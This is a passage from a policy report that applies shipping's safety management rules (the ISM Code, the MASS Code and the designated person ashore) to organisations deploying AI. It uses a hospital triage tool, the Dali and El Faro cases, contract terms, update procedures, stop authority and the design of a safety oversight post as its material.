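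After the crash, Uber committed to building a safety management system for its test vehicles within five years, which implies that the test programme did not already have a complete one. According to Macrae, Uber's manufacturing partner, Volvo, expected large-scale deployment of self-driving cars to take about as long. The safety system might therefore have been ready only when large numbers of the cars were already on the roads. Shipping law, by contrast, requires a company to hold its certificate before its ships can trade.

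The Uber case gives deployers a good reason to do as shipping does and have a working SMS before they use an AI system in ways that could hurt people, including in trials. It doesn't prove that an SMS would have saved the pedestrian. Uber also built and operated its system, so it had more control over the technology than most deployers will have.

### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) comes closest to extending the ISM Code to AI. It covers cargo ships on which computers, or people off the ship, do some of the crew's work. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code.

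Governments will first gain experience with the voluntary version. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the committee planned to set up a group at its December 2026 session to organise this phase. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. The voluntary period would last five and a half years, whereas the ISM Code became binding on the first ships less than five years after its adoption. A deployer whose provider changes models every few months can't wait that long for settled rules.

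The MASS Code keeps the ISM Code and adds to it. A company that intends to operate an autonomous ship should extend its existing SMS to cover the automated and remote work. The SMS should apply on the ship and at any remote operations centre, where people ashore control the ship. The company should document how it divides tasks between the two. A separate firm that runs the centre may have its own SMS and certificates, provided it makes clear how its SMS relates to the company's.

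The company should write procedures for every foreseeable way of operating the ship, including what to do when the automation fails. It should plan for emergencies that involve several locations, monitor how well the automated functions perform, and consider the stress on the people involved. Every ship should still have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. Crew members and remote operators should receive enough time and information to understand a situation before they take control. Safety drivers and triage nurses need the same support.

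Some provisions directly address the differences between conventional ships and AI. A software update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require a new survey before the next scheduled one. If a change alters how the ship operates, the company should repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment. IMO's example is remote operators approved to control one ship who then take on a second. A hospital should likewise reassess the risks before a nurse who supervises one department's triage list also takes on another's.

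A deployer could also borrow the idea of a fallback state, a safe condition chosen in advance that the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. For a triage tool, this could mean that nurses go back to ranking patients themselves.

The rules on records transfer less well. Ships need to keep their logs for at least 30 days, which is long enough to investigate a collision. If a triage tool slightly underrates one group of patients, the bias might take months to become apparent. Article 26 will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is a better minimum but may still be too short.

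In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues that a late draft of the MASS Code defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention but then requires human oversight of them. She questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The tension is real, but the oversight requirement is more useful to a deployer than the definition. A tool can rank patients by itself while a nurse remains able to overrule it.

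In *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, a doctoral thesis completed before IMO adopted the MASS Code, Twomey (2025) raises the broader objection that autonomous shipping is too new and varied for compliance with set rules to show that it is safe. He argues that operators should instead make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They should also keep looking for new hazards throughout the system's life. His argument applies at least as strongly to AI on land, where a hospital and a bank may use similar models for different purposes.

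Governments also had reservations. IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session* records general support for finalising the code, but the Cook Islands was concerned that it took too little account of the human element. Another delegation said there was not yet enough experience of remote operations centres to decide how some existing rules should apply to them. Delegates also pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships.

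IMO's decision to build on the ISM Code shows that maritime regulators think a company's SMS can cover autonomous systems. No results yet show whether they are right. Flag States and certifying bodies will also oversee autonomous ships, while most organisations that deploy AI lack such oversight.

### Do safety methods carry over between industries?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that safety work must start from scratch. They find the same organisational failings in disasters across nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation and banking, including constant hurry and a dislike of bad news. For example, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank found that its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that led to its collapse. The same thing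 could happen in a hospital whose managers dislike the results of an audit. If many industries share these failings, many of the remedies should also work across industries.

Some safety methods have already moved successfully between industries. Independent accident investigation began in aviation in 1912, and according to Macrae it has since spread to other kinds of transport and begun to reach health care. HSSIB is an example in health care.

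Evidence from the software industry also suggests that organisational methods can cope with fast-changing technology. Large internet companies use site reliability engineering, in which a team sets in advance how much failure it will accept. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds this "error budget", the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can often override the delay, but must justify doing so afterwards. Kroll and colleagues note that this works partly because companies lose money when their services are down. A deployer of AI may not have this incentive when the people harmed are outsiders.

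These examples make it plausible that safety methods carry over, but they do not show how much the methods help. Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had suffered disasters. Other organisations may have had the same failings and avoided disaster, and a fair test would have to include them.

The argument against borrowing from shipping is that organisations may adopt the appearance of safety without the substance, which researchers call symbolic compliance. Kroll and colleagues also provide much of the evidence for this argument. They cite research on American employers that provided only the minimum paperwork needed to satisfy rules on sexual harassment. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as a formality. A large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none, because it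 hides the risks that matter.

IMO's 2024 panel found that companies do not always put the ISM Code into practice, even though they can lose their certificates and port officers can detain their ships. An AI deployer that copies the Code's paperwork without facing either threat has even less reason to make the system work.

Both sides can be right, because organisations in different industries fail in similar ways and also respond to new safety rules by producing paperwork. The practical test of a safety procedure is whether the problems it uncovers can change a decision. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that allowing staff to raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to act on them.

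Before copying a practice from shipping, a deployer can therefore ask what failure it would reveal and what people would then have to do. Practising how to work without the triage tool is easy to justify on both counts, because it shows whether nurses can still rank patients themselves, and managers can arrange more training if they can't. A certificate that stays valid for five years while the model changes fifteen times reveals very little.

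The hospital group from the earlier example could settle the second question before it launches the tool. Its staff ranked 40 in every 1,000 urgent patients too low without the tool, and 30 with it. Senior clinicians could review a random sample of 1,000 urgent cases each quarter, and the hospital could commit in writing to stop using the tool if they found more than 40 errors. If the true rate stayed at 30, chance would trigger the rule in about 3 per cent of quarters. A manager who wanted to keep the tool anyway would have to sign a written explanation.

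## Dividing responsibility among managers, owners and suppliers

A rule for withdrawing an unsafe tool works only if somebody has the authority to apply it. A deployer should decide who that is first, before it writes procedures or plans audits. Shipping law makes one company responsible for each ship, but other firms often employ the crew and hold the money and the technical records. The responsible company can therefore have to answer for things it doesn't control. A hospital that buys an AI tool starts in much the same position.

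### One certificate, several companies

Under the ISM Code's definition of the company, a manager can take the owner's place. An owner who hires a manager therefore passes the Code's duties to that manager, who obtains the Document of Compliance.

The definition settles who has the duties but not who has the means to carry them out. One seafarer told IMO's 2024 panel that when a manager holds the certificate, the owner still controls the ship's budget, which affects how quickly stores and spare parts arrive. Suppose a manager knows a pump needs replacing, but the owner won't approve the cost until next quarter. If an auditor finds the worn pump, the auditor records the non-conformity against the manager.

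Managers also subcontract. One firm may recruit the crew, another maintain the machinery, and a third may even carry out the internal audits. Most groups the panel interviewed thought the Code did not suit companies that work this way. A flag State official said that the manager sometimes has no access to the technical files or crewing documents its subcontractors hold, which makes the company's audit very hard to complete. Another official had met many companies that could not effectively monitor their crew management.

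Half of the groups said that company structure harmed the way companies apply the Code. Others thought it made no difference, because senior managers remain responsible under any structure. They do, but that is little help to a manager who can't get the files or the money. The panel's evidence shows how divided companies can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because the panel did not compare ships run by their owners with ships run by hired managers.

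The panel proposed that the Code should state explicitly that a company keeps ultimate responsibility for everything it delegates. Subcontractors would have to open all their relevant systems and documents, and companies would have to check their crewing agencies properly. An owner who hires a manager would have to provide enough resources for safe operation and name a contact for the designated person ashore. These proposals would give managers the money and information they need to meet the responsibility they already have.

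### The master's authority

The master needs overriding authority because the office may want something different. A master who thinks a storm is too dangerous can stay in port, even if a customer is waiting for the cargo.

Seven of the 273 seafarers who wrote answers for the IMO panel's survey raised problems with the master's authority. One wrote that it existed "only on paper" and that a manager ashore actually controlled the ship. Others said that commercial pressure could override it, or that masters who used it needed protection from "negative repercussions". A master who is entitled to delay a ship may still fear losing the next contract for doing so.

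Audits and inspections rarely record problems with the master's responsibility and authority. Between 2019 and 2023, such problems accounted for 2.2 per cent of the non-conformities that recognized organizations found in companies and 2.3 per cent of those they found on ships. The share in Asia-Pacific port inspections was 1.9 per cent. The panel thought that auditors and inspectors probably find these problems hard to detect. This is plausible because an auditor can check that the SMS contains the required statement, but the manual would not record a phone call in which the office talks a master out of waiting.

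The problem could also be uncommon, since seven out of 273 is less than 3 per cent, although the survey had no question specifically about authority. To learn how often offices overrule masters, researchers would have to ask masters in confidence about particular decisions. The panel recommended better protection for masters and a right to report breaches directly to the flag State or port State.

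### The Dali

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Six highway workers died when the bridge collapsed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025). Grace Ocean owned the ship, and Synergy managed it and provided the crew. The classification society ClassNK had issued the ship's safety management certificate on behalf of Singapore, the flag State.

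A loose wire caused the first blackout, which also left the ship without propulsion and steering. The crew restored power within 58 seconds, but the ship lost it again about a minute later because of a fuel pump. Two generators were getting their fuel through a flushing pump, which is meant to clear fuel out of the pipes for maintenance. Unlike the proper supply pumps, it had no back-up and could not restart by itself after a power cut.

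In 2020 Grace Ocean modified the fuel system while fitting exhaust-cleaning equipment, and the new layout allowed the flushing pump to feed those two generators. By March 2024 crews had relied on that pump alone for at least seven months, partly because cleaning the normal pumps and pipes would have taken several days. ClassNK told investigators that it would not have accepted the practice.

Synergy's managers did not know that the ship's crew was using a flushing pump to supply fuel to the generators. They were in touch with the ship at least daily, could see live data from its equipment, and inspected it twice a year for a week or more. Two of their inspection reports included photographs of the pump, one showing pressure on its gauges. But nobody in the office had used this information to check which pump was feeding the generators. The pump was not on the inspectors' checklist, and the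 fuel plan in Synergy's SMS did not mention it. The NTSB found that the crew of at least one other Synergy ship had also used a flushing pump this way, and judged the company's oversight inadequate.

The NTSB did not blame the pump for the first blackout, so closer oversight of the pump would not have kept the engine running. The case is better evidence of how a manager can overlook a risky practice than of why the bridge collapsed.

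The builder and the operator also disagreed over the loose wire. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which built the ship, had recommended checking such connections every three years but had not specified how. Synergy's staff had inspected the switchboard three days before the accident and reported nothing abnormal. After the investigation, the builder insisted that the owner and operator were responsible for inspection and maintenance, according to the maritime news site gCaptain. The NTSB made recommendations to both HD Hyundai and Synergy.

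American prosecutors charged the ship's operator and a supervisor in May 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Criminal charges filed against ship operators in Baltimore's Key Bridge collapse* (2026). In June, AP (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged the chief engineer with failing to tell the US Coast Guard about hazardous conditions on board. Schuler's *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision* (2026) reported that he admitted criminal conduct in a deferred prosecution agreement.

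The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to propose revising the ISM Code so that companies look for hazards before an accident as well as after one. So far, IMO is considering the Dali's lessons for its guidelines but not for the Code. According to Bureau Veritas' *III 12 Summary Report* (2026), another classification society's account of the July 2026 meeting, the draft plan for the guidelines covers fragmented and virtual companies but rules out new prescriptive requirements. This work is therefore unlikely to make an owner's duty to fund safe operation binding.

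### Who answers inside the deployer

The Code mentions top management's commitment only in its preamble. All the groups the IMO panel interviewed wanted stronger provisions on top management's responsibility. Aviation already has such provisions. The international standard that the NTSB cites as a model requires each organisation to name an "accountable executive", who answers for the whole safety management system.

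A deployer can borrow this idea without waiting for IMO. In the hospital group with four emergency departments, the accountable executive for the triage tool should be able to withdraw it and to pay for what safety requires, such as clinicians' time to review cases. If the executive has to ask a finance director for that money, the hospital group has recreated the split between a ship's manager and its owner. The executive doesn't have to watch the tool from day to day, because the AI oversight lead monitors the safety of the deployer's AI systems.

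*Maritime AI* (Waters and Ryan, 2025), a law firm's checklist, offers a sample division of work for a shipowner testing an AI collision-avoidance system. The designated person ashore updates the safety management system and monitors use, the IT department vets vendors, lawyers review contracts, the operations department measures performance, and the crew give feedback. The list is a useful start, but it doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a new version of the model is safe to install. It also gives senior executives the role of "buy-in and leadership", which is vaguer than accountability for the result.

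Hiring a good supplier doesn't remove the buyer's responsibility. Waters and Ryan explain that, under English law, a shipowner who must take due care to make a ship seaworthy remains responsible even if a contractor's negligence made it unseaworthy. They expect courts to apply this rule to faults in safety-critical AI, including faults the owner could not detect. Different law governs hospitals, but a hospital would be wise to plan as if the same rule applied.

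### What to settle in the contract

IMO's panel wanted the Code to require owners and subcontractors to support the responsible company. A deployer has to get similar support from its provider by contract. No study of the Code tested contract terms for AI, so the terms below are inferences from the problems the panel and the NTSB found.

A hospital can't assess a change it hasn't heard about, so the contract should require notice, perhaps 30 days ahead, of anything that could alter the tool's rankings. This includes retraining, a changed threshold, or a switch to a different underlying model if the provider builds on another firm's technology. The hospital also needs the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Urgent security repairs can't wait a month, so the provider could give notice of those within a day of making them.

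Access to logs needs as much care. On the Dali, investigators could copy only six hours of data from the voyage data recorder, a ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box. To get the full 30 days, the NTSB had to take the memory to the manufacturer's premises in Texas and use software that the ship did not carry. A hospital could face the same problem if only its provider can read the logs. For every patient, the contract should entitle the hospital to the input data, the ranking, the model version and any nurse's decision to overrule the ranking, in a format that ordinary software can open. The hospital should keep this access after the contract ends, because an investigation may start later.

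Both sides should also agree to share information about incidents. A provider can learn of faults from all its customers, while each customer sees only its own. After the accident, the NTSB recommended that the Dali's builder find other ships whose engines shut down in the same way when cooling-water pressure fell, and alert their owners. A contract can arrange such warnings in advance by requiring the provider to alert every customer within, say, two days of learning about a dangerous fault, even if it has not yet found the cause. The hospital would report its own incidents to the provider without identifying patients.

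When something goes wrong, the hospital will probably need the provider's engineers. Finding the Dali's loose wire took almost five weeks and three visits by the builder's specialists. The ship's owner and manager wrote in Synergy Marine Group's *NTSB Board Meeting Update on MV DALI* (2025) that they had made staff, records and technical information available throughout. A hospital shouldn't have to rely on goodwill for such cooperation, so the contract should oblige the provider to preserve the version of the system involved and make its engineers available within days. The contract should also let an independent expert examine the system, because the provider has an interest in what the investigation finds.

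The hospital must be free to stop using the tool at once, on its own judgement and without penalty. The payment terms can undermine this right. If the hospital has to pay for a minimum number of rankings each month, its managers have a reason to keep using it even when its reliability is in doubt.

A single hospital may be too small a customer to win all these terms. It could negotiate jointly with other hospitals, limit the tool to tasks in which a mistake does little harm, or buy from another vendor. Waters and Ryan warn that if a vendor could not explain its system clearly, others may argue that the shipowner should have chosen a different one.

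### Managing a model update

Notice of an update is useful only if the deployer knows what to do with it. Management of change is a set procedure for assessing and approving a change before it takes effect. The ISM Code does not explicitly require this procedure, and both the IMO panel and the NTSB want it to. The NTSB's examples of changes that need assessment include different staffing levels, engineering modifications and a new type of fuel.

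An update to the triage tool could follow the steps below, which are inferred from these general principles and are not an established method for AI.

1. The AI oversight lead records the provider's notice and puts one person in charge of the change.
2. That person finds out what will differ, including what nurses will see on the screen and what data the tool will need. A change that cannot affect the rankings can go through a shorter review.
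3. Nurses, IT staff and a senior clinician list what could go wrong. For example, nurses may have learned to correct for a weakness in the old version, and would now overcorrect.
4. The hospital runs both versions on past cases that clinicians have already reviewed.
5. The accountable executive, or a deputy named in advance, approves the update, rejects it or sets conditions, and records the reasons.
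6. Managers brief the nurses, and IT staff confirm that they can restore the old version.
7. One department starts using the new version while the other three keep the old one. The hospital decides beforehand what results would make it switch back.
8. After a month, the person in charge compares the results with the test, asks nurses how they are really using the tool, and recommends whether the other departments should follow.

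The test on past cases should compare the two versions patient by patient, because total error counts don't show which patients are affected. Suppose that out of 1,000 urgent patients, the old version ranked 30 too low and the new one ranks 28 too low. The new version may have corrected 14 of the old errors and made 12 new ones. If nine of the 12 newly misranked patients are over 80, the update may have shifted harm onto older people, and the hospital should ask the provider for an explanation before approving it.

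If a provider replaced its model every four months, the hospital would have to carry out this procedure three times a year. The hospital should include that cost when it decides whether to buy the tool.

Some changes come without notice from the provider. A classification society approved the plans for the Dali's modified fuel system, but when the crew later made a practice of running two generators on the flushing pump alone, nobody ashore assessed that change. Nurses might similarly start using the triage tool's rankings to decide who can go home, although nobody has tested the tool for that purpose. A new use should therefore trigger the same review as a new model.

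### A right to stop that staff can use

Someone on the spot must be able to act when a fault appears, even at night. According to Bureau Veritas, the casualty lessons that IMO's sub-committee approved in July 2026 emphasise stop-work authority, which lets workers halt a job they think is unsafe. Masters have had a stronger power for decades, and the complaints about it suggest that a written right is not enough. Staff also need a practical way to use it and confidence that doing so won't count against them.

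In the hospital, any nurse should be able to disregard a single ranking, and the nurse in charge of a shift should be able to switch off the tool for the whole department. Stopping the tool should take one action, such as pressing an on-screen button, and need nobody's permission. Nurses must then have a manual method ready and enough colleagues to carry it out. The nurse who stops the tool need only give a one-line reason at the time, and the AI oversight lead can investigate later. Somebody outside the shift should decide when to restart the tool, so that the nurse who stopped it isn't pressured to turn it back on.

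Managers may worry about stopping the tool unnecessarily, and the hospital can estimate how many errors this would cause. At the earlier rates of 40 errors per 1,000 urgent patients without the tool and 30 with it, an unnecessary stop would cause an average of 0.2 extra errors in a shift with 20 urgent patients. If a bad update raised the tool's error rate to 200 per 1,000, leaving it on would cause an average of 3.2 more errors in that shift than ranking by hand.

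On these figures, stopping the tool is the better choice whenever the chance of such a fault is above about 6 per cent, so a nurse doesn't need to think a fault is likely before stopping it. The calculation leaves out the extra time manual ranking takes, which would raise the threshold in a crowded department.

The hospital must also check that the right to stop the tool works in practice. A year without stops could mean that the tool is reliable or that nurses are afraid to stop it, and an auditor could not tell which by reading the policy. A drill on a night shift would show whether the nurse in charge can find the stop button and how long the department takes to switch to working without the tool. Confidential interviews could show whether anyone had wanted to stop the tool but felt unable to.

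## Appointing the person who oversees safety

When a nurse switches off a triage tool at night, the AI oversight lead has to find out what went wrong and persuade managers to fix it. Shipping companies have had a similar post, the designated person ashore (DPA), since the ISM Code became binding. A company can fill the post with a single letter of appointment, but giving the person enough time, knowledge and influence to change a decision is harder, and auditors rarely record when a company fails to do this.

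### What section 4 requires

Section 4 of the ISM Code creates the post in two sentences, and IMO has not changed their wording since 1993. *The ISM designated person ashore* (2018), a commentary by Captain Bertrand Apperry, a consultant on the Code, examines both sentences phrase by phrase. AFCAN, the French ship captains' association, published it.

The DPA must provide a link between the company and "those on board". The commentary takes this to mean the whole crew, because the Code would otherwise have named the master. Crews already have ordinary ways to reach the office. A chief engineer, for example, talks to the technical superintendent. The DPA gives crews another route when these channels fail, perhaps because a manager blocks a request, the master is part of the problem, or a junior seafarer is afraid to complain to a superior.

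Captains at the company that ran the Herald of Free Enterprise needed such a bypass. Before the ship capsized, they had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were open, a more powerful ballast pump, and stability calculations for the way their ferries were sailing. According to AFCAN, the requests stopped with people in the operations department who lacked the expertise to judge them, and the captains got no answer.

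The DPA must have direct access to the highest level of management. The Code does not define this level, but the commentary describes it as the level that makes decisions, especially about money.

The DPA's responsibility and authority must include monitoring the safety of each ship's operation. Nobody can watch a ship continuously from an office, and visits, drill reports and maintenance records mostly show what has already happened. AFCAN's commentary therefore treats the master as the DPA's representative on board, since the Code separately makes masters responsible for verifying that people observe its requirements. This works if the master is careful, but if the master is the hazard, the DPA depends on hearing from the rest of the crew.

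The designated person ashore (DPA) must ensure that ships receive adequate resources and support from the shore. The DPA needs to see what each ship asked for, what the office decided and what work was done. Waiting for complaints is not enough, because crews often give up after a refusal. The DPA also has to judge which requests concern safety, since crews sometimes present ordinary wishes as safety needs.

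Section 4 does not give the DPA explicit power to stop a ship or overrule a manager. The DPA's influence therefore depends largely on how top management responds to warnings.

### Where the idea came from and what IMO advises

Most shipping companies had a marine superintendent in charge of safety long before the Herald capsized. The British proposal that followed the disaster added somebody to check on the people running the ships.

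IMO's 2007 guidance on DPAs' qualifications, reproduced in *Designated Person Ashore* (Sollien, Jensen and Schøyen, 2014), sets out three ways to qualify. A DPA may have a relevant degree or similar qualification in management, engineering or physical science, be a certified ship's officer with experience at sea, or have any other formal education and at least three years' senior experience in ship management.

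The guidance also asks that the DPA be trained in the Code and in how to examine and question people, and have taken part in at least one audit of a marine management system. The DPA should be able to present safety matters to top management and win lasting support for improvements. The company should keep documents proving that its DPA is qualified.

A DPA can therefore qualify without having worked at sea. But Sollien and colleagues think only someone with a strong maritime background can do the job, because a DPA has to understand how a ship works and ask officers questions they may find unpleasant. All four DPAs they interviewed were former captains.

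Under the guidance, it is essential that DPAs can report to the highest level of management. The Code itself is weaker on independence, because it calls for internal auditors to be independent but not the DPA. AFCAN's commentary proposes amending section 4 to make the DPA independent of operational departments.

Further IMO guidance lists many processes for the DPA to monitor, including incident analysis, internal audits and revisions to the SMS. Some companies also put the DPA in charge of the SMS. That could make the DPA better informed, but a person who wrote a procedure may be slow to see that it doesn't work.

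### Two company charts

Sollien and colleagues compared the organisation charts of two companies. At V.Ships Norway, which manages ships for their owners, the DPA reports to a director of marine safety and quality but may also go directly to the managing director, and the chart includes a route that bypasses the managing director and leads to the board. At the ferry company Color Line Marine, the DPA sits closer to the managing director and further from the technical inspectors.

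According to the researchers, the important difference is the formal line to the board. The Code does not require one, nor does it specify whether the "highest level of management" means the managing director or the board. A company can therefore comply even if its DPA can take concerns no higher than the managing director, who may withhold a serious warning from the board so that everything looks good.

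The danger is greatest when a DPA finds a problem serious enough to keep a ship in port. Sollien and colleagues think a DPA is unlikely to report a major non-conformity without first consulting senior managers, who could press the DPA to classify it as less serious to avoid a delay. They suggest that reporting directly to the chairman might be better in such cases. They argue that, other things being equal, a DPA with access to the chairman can escalate a problem further, but they don't claim that either company's structure is safer overall.

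The four DPAs were content with their position. All had direct access to top management and were willing to take a matter there if they could not settle it with the technical department first. They said their companies took their reports seriously, and they could order safety equipment if they justified the cost. They considered trust their most important tool.

These answers show that the role can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. The DPAs came from only three companies and were describing their own authority. The other two people interviewed were a classification society's representative and a specialist in the Code. A fuller study would have included seafarers who had asked a DPA for help and managers whose decisions a DPA had opposed.

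### Why audits miss a weak appointment

Seafarers were less satisfied. Seven of the 273 who wrote answers for IMO's 2024 study complained about the DPA's role, competence, independence or authority. One called most DPAs ineffective and the position "relatively toothless". Some wrote that the DPA was "not impartial" because of close ties to senior management. Two reported poor communication between DPAs and their ships. One pointed out that every seafarer needs a certificate, but a company could appoint anybody as DPA.

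Seafarers called DPAs both powerless and too close to the people in power. Both can be true, because a DPA in senior management can have excellent access and still be unwilling to challenge colleagues.

People interviewed for the IMO study thought that the Code described the role fairly clearly but that companies did not implement it properly. Workload was one of their concerns. A company representative said the task was too big for one person and that a risk management team should share the responsibility. A port State control official suggested giving each DPA only a few ships, so that the DPA could get to know the crews.

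Audits recorded few of these problems. Of the non-conformities that recognized organizations found in companies from 2019 to 2023, only 0.9 per cent concerned the DPA, compared with 21.8 per cent for maintenance. On ships, the DPA's share was 0.2 per cent. A small share is partly expected, because section 4 is short and gives auditors less to check than the maintenance rules do. The figures can't show how many DPAs lack influence.

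As with the master's authority, an auditor can learn little from the paperwork. The auditor can confirm that a company has named a DPA, that the organisation chart links the DPA to the chief executive, and that posters on the ship give a telephone number. These checks don't show what happened when the DPA last opposed a budget cut, and the DPA may not want to tell an outsider.

Auditors may also see a problem without recording it. The classification society DNV GL told Sollien and colleagues that it was not uncommon for its surveyors to meet DPAs on board who hardly had the recommended qualifications. But DNV GL saw its job as reviewing the ship's SMS, not the DPA's qualifications. AFCAN complains in its commentary that some certifying bodies even accept a chief executive as the DPA. Such a DPA has full access to top management but cannot act as a check on it.

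### The El Faro

On 1 October 2015 the American cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin, killing all 33 people on board. The U.S. Coast Guard's investigation report, *Steam Ship El Faro* (2017), describes an overloaded safety department at TOTE Services, which operated the ship. The designated person ashore (DPA) was also manager of safety and operations. The DPA and one assistant, who was also the property manager, oversaw 25 vessels around the world.

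The company had planned to add a third person, but in August 2015 it decided to leave the post empty and divided its duties among existing staff. Even if the designated person ashore and the assistant had each worked 1,700 hours a year and spent all of that time overseeing vessels, they would have had only about 2.6 hours a week for each vessel.

Masters had also lost the shore staff with nautical training who had helped them plan voyages and monitor storms until a reorganisation that began in 2013. A single manager who had never held a mariner's credential replaced a team of managers who had served as deck officers. The company had a hurricane plan to protect its port facilities, but none for ships at sea.

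As the El Faro approached the hurricane, the DPA had been out of the office for a few days and did not know where the ship was in relation to the storm. Nobody else ashore was tracking this. At 6.59 a.m., with the ship flooding and her engine stopped, the master rang the DPA and got voicemail. He then called an emergency centre, whose operators spoke to him for about seven minutes before connecting him to the DPA at 7.07. The ship's voice recording ends at 7.39, with the master still on the bridge.

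The company's manual showed a direct line between the master and the DPA, as the Code intends, and the master eventually got through. By then the DPA could do little except alert the rescue services and look for a salvage company.

Responding to the report in *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the head of the U.S. Coast Guard considered the master's decision to sail close to the hurricane by far the most prominent cause. But he found that the company had also failed to give the master the support from shore that the ISM Code requires. A former DPA had told investigators that the company deliberately stopped helping masters plan for heavy weather. The head of the Coast Guard called this "irresponsible and inexcusable". According to the boating magazine PassageMaker, investigators also concluded that the company's SMS did not identify heavy weather as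 a risk.

The case is better evidence that a DPA needs resources than that a DPA needs independence. Even a DPA free to challenge the chief executive would have needed time or staff to notice where the ship was heading. The case also supports giving the crew their own link to the shore, because the ship's mates had urged the master to change course and he had not. The U.S. Coast Guard's investigators recommended a system for crew at sea to alert the DPA or the Coast Guard anonymously to urgent dangers, though it would help only if someone ashore was ready to respond.

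### The DPA's legal exposure

A DPA who receives a warning and fails to pass it on may have to explain the failure in court. According to AFCAN's commentary, the maximum penalty in the United Kingdom is a £5,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. Its author admits that he mentions this to DPAs partly to frighten them a little.

Sollien and colleagues found little sign that DPAs were held to account in this way. After the cargo ship Full City ran aground in Norway and spilled oil, for example, a court convicted the master and the third officer. The researchers looked at nine British accident investigations and two prominent Norwegian cases, and none of the reports specifically discussed the DPA's role. Investigators often examined the company's SMS as a whole instead.

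Insurers disagreed about whether a DPA needs personal cover. Two firms that sold it told DPAs they needed it, for instance because an employer might go bankrupt or have conflicting interests. A third, ITIC, thought separate cover unnecessary. The large marine insurers Gard and Skuld did not offer it and mentioned limited demand. All four DPAs believed they could be blamed for an accident if they had been negligent, but none had bought special insurance.

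Sollien and colleagues could not settle the question, but thought most of the evidence suggested that DPAs were no more exposed than other employees. That is a reasonable reading, though their search was small. An organisation looking for someone to blame can still easily pick the person with "safety" in their title, so the finding offers little reassurance to an individual DPA.

Written records can help or harm a DPA. An audit report might show that the DPA knew about a defect and did nothing. But a dated warning to the managing director shows that the DPA passed the problem on, and shifts attention to what the managing director did next.

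### Roles that deployers already have

Many deployers already employ somebody with a similar job. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires public authorities, and many companies that handle personal data, to appoint a data protection officer. Like a designated person ashore, this officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The regulation also bars the organisation from telling the officer how to do the job and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it, protections that section 4 of the ISM Code does not provide.

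A data protection officer may have other duties that do not create a conflict of interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that such a conflict may exist if the officer also decides why and how the organisation processes personal data. A deployer could adapt this test by barring anyone who chose the triage tool or sets its thresholds from overseeing its safety. The data protection officer is not ideal for the whole job, though, because a tool can handle personal data lawfully and still rank patients badly.

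The English health service has a closer match, the clinical safety officer. Its safety standard DCB0160 requires any organisation that deploys health software to appoint one, who must be an experienced, registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. A companion standard requires the software's manufacturer to appoint one too, so each side has a named clinician to discuss hazards with the other. A hospital could add oversight of an AI triage tool to this officer's duties instead of creating a second post. The same officer would be less suited to overseeing software that screens job applicants.

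US federal agencies have chief AI officers, who have more power than a DPA but less independence. Under a White House memorandum of April 2025, they are to promote the use of AI as well as manage its risks, and they can waive required safeguards for a particular high-impact system if they justify this in writing. They can thus make decisions that a DPA can only influence, but an officer whose success depends on spreading AI has a reason to grant the waiver.

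### Designing the AI oversight lead's post

No study has tested how best to design this post for AI, so the advice below is an inference from shipping and from these other roles.

Whether an organisation should create a separate post depends partly on its size. AFCAN's commentary describes three arrangements in shipping companies. In the first, the fleet or marine superintendent is also the designated person ashore (DPA), and has to judge whether their own department gave a ship what it needed. In the second, the DPA is a manager from outside operations, such as the head of quality or finance, who is independent but may lack technical knowledge and time. The third is a separate safety department with its own staff and budget. This is the only arrangement the commentary's author fully approves of, but he or she has found DPAs who are truly separate from operations mainly in large or wealthy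 companies.

A small deployer can combine the safety post with another post if it chooses the combination carefully. A hospital's head of clinical quality could oversee the triage tool, but neither the manager responsible for shortening queues nor the chief executive should.

A deployer can decide between one person and a team by estimating the work. Suppose that in the hospital group with four emergency departments, one tool takes 84 days of the lead's time a year: 15 for three updates at five days each, 45 for incidents at a day a week for 45 weeks, and 24 for a half-day visit to each department every month. Three such tools would take 204 days if each visit covered all of them. That is almost a full working year, so a fourth tool would require a second person.

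However large the team, staff should know one lead by name, because team members can easily assume that a colleague is dealing with a problem. The lead also needs a deputy with the same powers who takes over during every absence. The El Faro's master needed several minutes to reach a DPA who was away from the office.

For everyday matters, the lead should report to the chief executive, who can act quickly and settle disputes between departments. The lead shouldn't work for the accountable executive, who may have argued for buying the tool. If the chief executive is the accountable executive, the lead needs another manager or a board member to turn to.

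In every case the safety lead should be able to go to the board without asking permission. Doing so can feel disloyal if it happens only in a crisis, so the board could meet the lead privately twice a year whether or not anything is wrong. Boards meet too rarely to handle daily problems, so the lead should also have access to the chief executive.

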